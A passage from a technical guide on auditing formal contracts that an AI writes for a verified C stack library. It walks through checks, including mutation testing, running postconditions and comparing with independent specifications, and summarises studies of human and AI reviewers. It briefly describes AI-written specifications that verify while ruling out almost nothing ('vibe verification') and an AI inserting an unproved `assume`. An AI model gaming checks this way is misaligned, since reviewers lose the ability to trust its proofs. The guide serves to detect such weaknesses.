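| Loop invariants | 5 | 0 |
| Lemmas | 9 | 0, once all have proofs |
| `assume` commands | 1 | 0, once the AI has removed it |
| **All** | **36** | **10** |

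A recipient who cares only about memory safety can skip the three definitions and read just the seven contracts. Steps 3 to 5 below mainly concern functional correctness.

### Step 1: List what VeriFast accepts without proof

A script lists every unproved lemma, `assume` command, command-line option, function without a contract and contract of an unverified function. It stops if the recipient has not approved every item. Verus has a similar built-in option, `--no-cheating`, which rejects assumptions and any function whose body Verus would otherwise accept without checking. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used this option.

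In the example, the script finds an unproved lemma and the command `assume(values != nil)` in `stack_pop`. The recipient sends both back to the AI, which proves the lemma and moves the condition into the precondition of `stack_pop`, where callers have to meet it.

The same script can look for contracts that ignore a function's inputs or results. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a check for Dafny, written in about 300 lines of code. It raises a serious warning if no postcondition depends on the input or none constrains the output, and a milder one if the postconditions constrain only part of the output. The warnings helped uncover five faulty specifications in three published, verified systems, including two in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The library's code appeared correct, but its contracts would also have allowed an encryption function that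 always returned a single zero byte.

This step can't establish whether a listed contract is true. It also accepts any postcondition that mentions the right names, even if their definitions are empty.

### Step 2: Call every exported function from a verified client

A short client shows that callers can meet the preconditions:

```c
int main()
//@ requires true;
//@ ensures true;
{
    struct stack *s = stack_create();
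    stack_push(s, 1);
    stack_push(s, 2);
    int x = stack_pop(s);
    //@ assert x == 2;
    stack_dispose(s);        // VeriFast reports an error here
    return 0;
}
```

The AI gave `stack_dispose` the precondition `stack(s, nil)`, so the function accepts only empty stacks, but the client's stack still holds the number 1. VeriFast accepted the library because nothing in it disposes of a non-empty stack.

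After the AI has corrected the contract, the recipient adds `assert false` at the end of the client and checks that VeriFast rejects it. If VeriFast accepts it, a contradictory postcondition could have made the whole client pass. The recipient also compiles and runs the client, in case `stack_create` aborts instead of returning.

A client that pushes two numbers says little about larger stacks. If `stack_push` required fewer than 100 elements, this `main` would still verify. A better client accepts any stack:

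```c
void push_any(struct stack *s, int value)
//@ requires stack(s, _);
//@ ensures stack(s, _);
{
    stack_push(s, value);
}
```

VeriFast accepts `push_any` only if the precondition of `stack_push` holds for every stack. Goldweber and colleagues use small proofs for the same purpose in Dafny, each showing that a precondition accepts an input, or a range of inputs, that callers should be able to use.

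### Step 3: Seed faults in the code

Mutation testing usually evaluates a test suite. A tool makes slightly altered copies of a program, called mutants, and counts how many the tests detect. VeriFast can take the place of the tests, and if it accepts a mutant that behaves wrongly, the contract is too weak.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) tried this on 794 Dafny programs with 40 kinds of change. Of 118,458 mutants, Dafny rejected 64.6% and accepted 25.7%, and most of the rest were not valid programs. In one accepted mutant, a method that should have collected the elements common to two arrays always returned an empty list. Dafny accepted it because the contract required every returned element to be in both arrays, but did not require the method to return every element the arrays shared.

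Some mutations don't change behaviour, so an accepted mutant doesn't always reveal a weak contract. Amaral and colleagues read 284 accepted mutants by hand. Of these, 157 left behaviour unchanged, 77 revealed weak contracts in five programs, and 50 remained unclear. The work took one person eight hours, or about 1.7 minutes per mutant.

Suppose a tool generates several hundred mutants of the stack library. The recipient discards those that do not compile or do not change the behaviour of an exported function, and picks 20 of the rest at random. VeriFast rejects all 20, including one in which `stack_push` stores 0 instead of `value` and another in which `stack_is_empty` returns the opposite answer.

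Let m be the share of such mutants that VeriFast would accept. The chance of 20 rejections in a row is (1 − m)²⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 14%, so 20 rejections out of 20 give a 95% upper bound of about 14% on m. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 rejections out of 59, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 out of 299.

The bound holds only for the kind of fault the recipient sampled, here small single edits. It doesn't cover a wrong algorithm or a misunderstood requirement. If the recipient picked the 20 faults by hand rather than at random, the calculation gives no bound even for small edits.

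VeriFast can also reject a mutant because proof annotations are missing, even when the contract allows the mutant's behavior. Suppose a mutant of `stack_push` inserts the new node in second place, and the contracts are the weaker ones from earlier, which record only the number of elements. The contract permits this because the count is right. VeriFast still rejects the mutant because it writes to the `next` field of the old first node, which is inside a closed `nodes` predicate. With a few more `open` and `close` commands, the mutant passes.

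The recipient can ask an AI to repair the annotations of each rejected mutant while keeping the exported contracts fixed. If a repair succeeds, the contract is too weak. If the AI fails, the contract probably excludes the fault, though the AI may have missed a proof. If five of the 20 cases remain unclear, the other 15 rejections support a bound of only 18%.

Seeded faults also measure the contract against the existing code, which may be wrong. Suppose the postcondition of `stack_size` is `result == size_of(values)`, where `size_of` is the faulty length function from earlier that gives every list size 0. Suppose also that the AI has written `stack_size` to match. VeriFast rejects a mutant that returns 1, although 1 is the right answer for a stack with one element.

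Goldweber and colleagues change the specification instead of the code. Suppose the contract of `stack_pop` promises a stack with at most as many elements as before:

```c
//@ ensures stack(s, ?n) &*& n <= count;
```

If a tool replaces `<=` with `<`, the code still verifies. The original contract therefore allowed a `stack_pop` that removes nothing, and the developer must decide whether that was intended. This method produces fewer irrelevant cases, because a verifier can often filter out changes that weaken a contract or leave its meaning the same. In experiments by Goldweber and colleagues, 61 changed specifications survived, of which they classed 13 as false alarms.

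### Step 4: Run the postconditions on good and bad outputs

A postcondition should accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and an auditor can often test this without the code. Xie and colleagues did so for the 1,006 programming-contest problems in VeriContest. Their tool Post2Exe translates a postcondition into a program and runs it on valid inputs paired with wrong outputs. The wrong outputs, a median of 2,610 per problem, come from faulty versions of the solution and from direct changes to the right answers.

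Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions and revealed 60 incomplete ones. In one problem, the program must return the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition did not rule out positions below −1, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8].

For the stack, the recipient translates the mathematical part of each postcondition into a short test program. Four of its cases are:

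| Call | Output to test | According to the requirement | According to the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| `stack_pop` on [2, 1] | returns 2, leaves [1] | right | right |
| `stack_pop` on [2, 1] | returns 1, leaves [2] | wrong | wrong |
| `stack_size` on [5] | returns 1 | right | **wrong** |
| `stack_size` on [5] | returns 0 | wrong | **right** |

The last two cases expose the faulty definition of `size_of` only because the expected answers come from the requirement. If the recipient had generated them by running the AI's code, the expected size would have been 0 and the contract would have passed. VeriContest's answers came from programs the contest websites had already accepted as correct.

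The choice of test cases matters too. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) compares contracts written by 24 language models and warns that some look right but are wrong. Some of these passed the tests written by the programs' developers, and automatically generated tests were critical in rejecting them.

When a postcondition can't be run, a proof can replace the test. Goldweber and colleagues illustrate this with a sorting contract that requires only ascending order. The tester writes a lemma stating that, for the input [42, 1, 500], the contract rejects the output [42, 500]. Dafny fails to prove it. The tester then reverses the claim, and Dafny proves that the contract accepts this output, even though it is missing the 1. The researchers wrote 70 such lemmas for five small specifications. Dafny proved 70% of them without help, and the others needed 1.7 extra lines on average.

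#### Testing claims about memory

The assertion `stack(s, values)` also specifies ownership of memory, which is harder to test. To check `P * Q` directly, a program would have to search for a way to split the heap into one part that satisfies P and another that satisfies Q, and a heap of n cells can be split in 2ⁿ ways.

Banerjee, Memarian and colleagues (2025) avoid this search in *Fulminate* by using a restricted form of separation logic from CN, a proof tool for C. Their tool adds runtime checks to a C program that track which memory each function owns. They demonstrated it on the memory allocator of a production hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Economou, Memarian and colleagues (2026) use the same contracts for runtime checks, random testing and proof. VeriFast users would first have to translate their contracts into CN's language. For a small library, it is simpler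 to run the ordinary client from step 2 with a memory-error detector, but this tests the code, not the contract.

### Step 5: Compare with an independent specification

Another person, or another AI system, now writes contracts for the six exported functions from the requirement alone, without seeing the AI's code or contracts. VeriFast can compare the two versions through a wrapper function:

```c
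int stack_size_check(struct stack *s)
//@ requires stack(s, ?values);
//@ ensures stack(s, values) &*& result == length(values);
{
    return stack_size(s);
}
```

The wrapper has the independent contract, and VeriFast uses the AI's contract to verify the call inside it. If the wrapper verifies, the AI's contract allows every call that the independent one allows and guarantees at least as much. To show that the two are equivalent, the recipient also needs a second wrapper that has the AI's contract and calls a function with the independent one. Goldweber and colleagues compare Dafny specifications in a similar way, with a lemma that one implies the other.

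By this stage, the AI has corrected `size_of`, and `stack_size` really counts the nodes. But VeriFast reported that the counter might overflow, so the AI added a condition to the precondition:

```c
int stack_size(struct stack *s);
//@ requires stack(s, ?values) &*& size_of(values) <= INT_MAX;
//@ ensures stack(s, values) &*& result == size_of(values);
```

VeriFast rejects the wrapper because a caller with an arbitrary stack can't meet the new condition. The AI's contract is better here because the independent author forgot that an `int` can't hold every possible length. The recipient can accept and document the limit, or ask for a larger return type. Ordinary tests would probably not have found the difference, which appears only in stacks with more than two billion elements. Once the recipient has settled the limit, a lemma still has to prove that `size_of` and `length` agree on every list.

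Truly independent contracts are hard to get from an AI system whose goal is to make them verify. Wang and colleagues found that models' contracts for Frama-C verified least often when the models saw only the requirement and the function's signature. For one class of programs with complex control flow, only 5 of 663 such contracts verified. They explain that the signature hides details such as memory accesses and loop behaviour. The comparison in step 5 needs fewer of these details because it involves only the exported contracts and no loop invariants. The recipient can therefore keep the code hidden from the second author, and should not treat a failed wrapper as proof that either version is wrong.

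If both authors misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, their contracts agree and the comparison finds nothing.

### Step 6: Read what remains

The ten remaining statements need a reader who knows how the product will use the library. Suppose the requirement does not mention what should happen when memory runs out. `stack_push` stops the whole program in that case, as its contract permits. Nothing in the first five steps compares this behaviour with the needs of the product. If the program must keep running, `stack_push` has to report failure:

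```c
int stack_push(struct stack *s, int value);
//@ requires stack(s, ?values);
//@ ensures result == 0 ? stack(s, values) : stack(s, cons(value, values));
```

This contract also has a weakness, because a function that did nothing and always returned 0 would satisfy it. Goldweber and colleagues found the same problem in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server. The contracts for two of its operations allowed an implementation that always returned an error, and the developers confirmed that this was a known issue. In the stack library, a test that pushes a number when plenty of memory is available would expose such an implementation.

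#### How well people detect wrong specifications

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested the common belief that people can check a system by reading its formal specification. The researchers gave 62 people rules for a robot team playing capture the flag, written in temporal logic, which describes the order and timing of events. For each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some plan that followed them could lose, or no plan could satisfy them.

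On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. They tended to call rules valid, and when the rules allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Participants experienced in formal methods scored higher, but they were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version.

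*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-written postconditions, which are closer to VeriFast's contracts. In the study, 86 programmers read short Python functions with English descriptions and judged whether a given postcondition was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

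In the worst example, a function returns the sorted elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect postcondition compared the result with

```python
sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the expression gives [1, 1] because it keeps both copies of 1 from the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong, whereas 92% recognised the correct version.

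Kaufman and colleagues found that AI-written explanations did not help. When an explanation left out part of what the postcondition required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. The study found no sign that experience improved accuracy. Programmers who caught a mistake took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who missed it.

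Both experiments are limited as evidence about VeriFast. Neither involved separation logic, and the participants did not have the audit's earlier results. The Python postconditions came from models now several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

Readers' favourable ratings are weak evidence that a specification is good. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in Frama-C's contract language rated AI-written contracts about as highly as reference contracts. The ratings measured how useful and accurate the contracts seemed. Kaufman and colleagues found no significant relationship between confidence and correct judgement.

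A recipient can make the reading easier. Siu and colleagues suggest showing several specifications and asking which one is valid, which avoids the tendency to approve whatever is on the page. Step 5 supplies pairs of specifications for this. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing example executions next to the formulas. For each contract in the stack library, the reader could write down one right and one wrong result before looking at the contract, then work out whether it accepts each result.

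A second reader helps little with mistakes that almost everyone misses. If two people each caught 49% of mistakes independently, together they would catch 74%. But only one reader in ten noticed the error in the common-elements postcondition, so two readers would catch it only 19% of the time.

### Using an AI as the reviewer

The same reasoning applies to an AI reviewer. Suppose an AI system writes 100 contracts and ten are wrong. A reviewer that misses a quarter of the mistakes, the rate that Tolmach and Klaus report for AI judges of Verus specifications, would leave two or three. But if six of the ten mistakes come from misreading the requirement, and the reviewer misreads it the same way, it will probably approve those six however carefully it reads, and so catch at most four. A second copy of the model that wrote the contracts is the most likely to share its misreadings. A different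 model may share fewer, though models trained on similar text can still have habits in common.

The recipient can reduce this dependence by giving the reviewer the requirement and the contract without the author's explanation, and by asking for a counterexample instead of a verdict. If the reviewer claims that the contract of `stack_size` accepts 0 for the stack [5], the recipient can confirm this by running the postcondition as in step 4, and a person can confirm that 0 is wrong. An approval can't be checked this way, so it should not replace any of the earlier steps.

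### PDD Kit: reviewing intent

Most programmers can't read formal contracts fluently, so GitHub Next moves their review earlier. In its prototype PDD Kit, published in November 2026, a planning assistant reads the existing code and asks the team the questions a careful reviewer would ask. It records the answers in an *intent artifact*, a document that links what the team wants to the formal specification. One entry might be "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." Two reviewers must approve the artifact.

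The kit turns whatever it can formalise into the Verus specification for the agent's proof. Tests cover the rest, such as the behaviour of an outside cryptography library. An AI reviewer looks for gaps and returns them to the coding agent. If the specification contradicts itself, the contradiction goes back to the team to resolve. The final pull request includes receipts showing whether each result was proved or tested.

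GitHub Next designed this process partly to prevent what it calls "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and proves statements that rule out almost nothing. If the process had been used for the stack library, the planning assistant might have asked at the start what `stack_push` should do when memory runs out. In the audit above, this question came up only in step 6.

PDD Kit still depends on the translation from English to Verus. If reviewers approve the right sentence but the formal version omits a case, the proof covers the wrong property. The results of Kaufman and colleagues are a warning, because incomplete English descriptions made programmers less accurate and more confident. Steps 3 to 5 would help check the translation. GitHub Next has not published measurements of how many mistakes PDD Kit prevents, and it describes its diagram of the time saved as illustrative.

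### Is it better to read contracts than code?

In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argues that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software development. To show how much work verification used to take, he cites the seL4 operating system kernel, whose 8,700 lines of C required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. If AI systems write the proofs, he expects that people will read the specification and no longer need to look at the AI-generated code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces. He concedes that the difficulty then moves to defining the right properties, but he thinks writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand, and that the risk of mistakes in translating between English and formal language is manageable.

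In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) interviews Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, who says readers can skip the proofs because Lean's kernel checks them. Other programs can check them too, and two of those are themselves verified. VeriFast normally produces no proof to recheck, so this argument is weaker for VeriFast.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but objects to the phrase "formally verified software". He argues that people don't need to review proofs, but do need to review the definitions, the model of the program and the prover, all of which are hard to check. A bug report is easier to trust because anyone can reproduce the failure. A proof makes a claim about every possible execution, so a single mistake in what it relies on can invalidate that claim. Keles wants people to say which properties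 of a program they have verified and to list what they trusted.

He also points out that readers used to rely on reputation. When researchers spent years verifying a compiler or a kernel, others assumed that they had not proved something trivial, and reviewers and later users examined the results. AI systems now produce far more verified code than reviewers and users can examine.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, add that someone has to choose the property before a proof can begin. Their example is a queue that several threads share, where someone must decide whether the goal is memory safety or first-in, first-out order, and whether allocation can fail. They also cite an AI agent that wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics, of which 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

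Kleppmann's argument is strongest for memory safety in a closed program, where almost no contracts need to be read. Reading thousands of lines of C to find a use-after-free would be a poor substitute for verification. For functional correctness, the advantage of reading contracts instead of code depends on how much shorter and clearer the contracts are. The postcondition `result == head(values)` is easier to check than pointer operations on a linked list. For a function such as the rhombus formula from Wang and colleagues' study, the contract may simply repeat the code, in which case reading it instead doesn't help.

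There is little evidence on whether people find mistakes more reliably in contracts or in code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 developers rated how well they understood code they had written themselves and code they had produced with an AI system. Eighteen gave both the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. These ratings are self-reported, and the programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested were confident too. A direct test would give two similar groups of programmers the same faulty functions, show one group the code and the other the contracts, and count the mistakes each group found.
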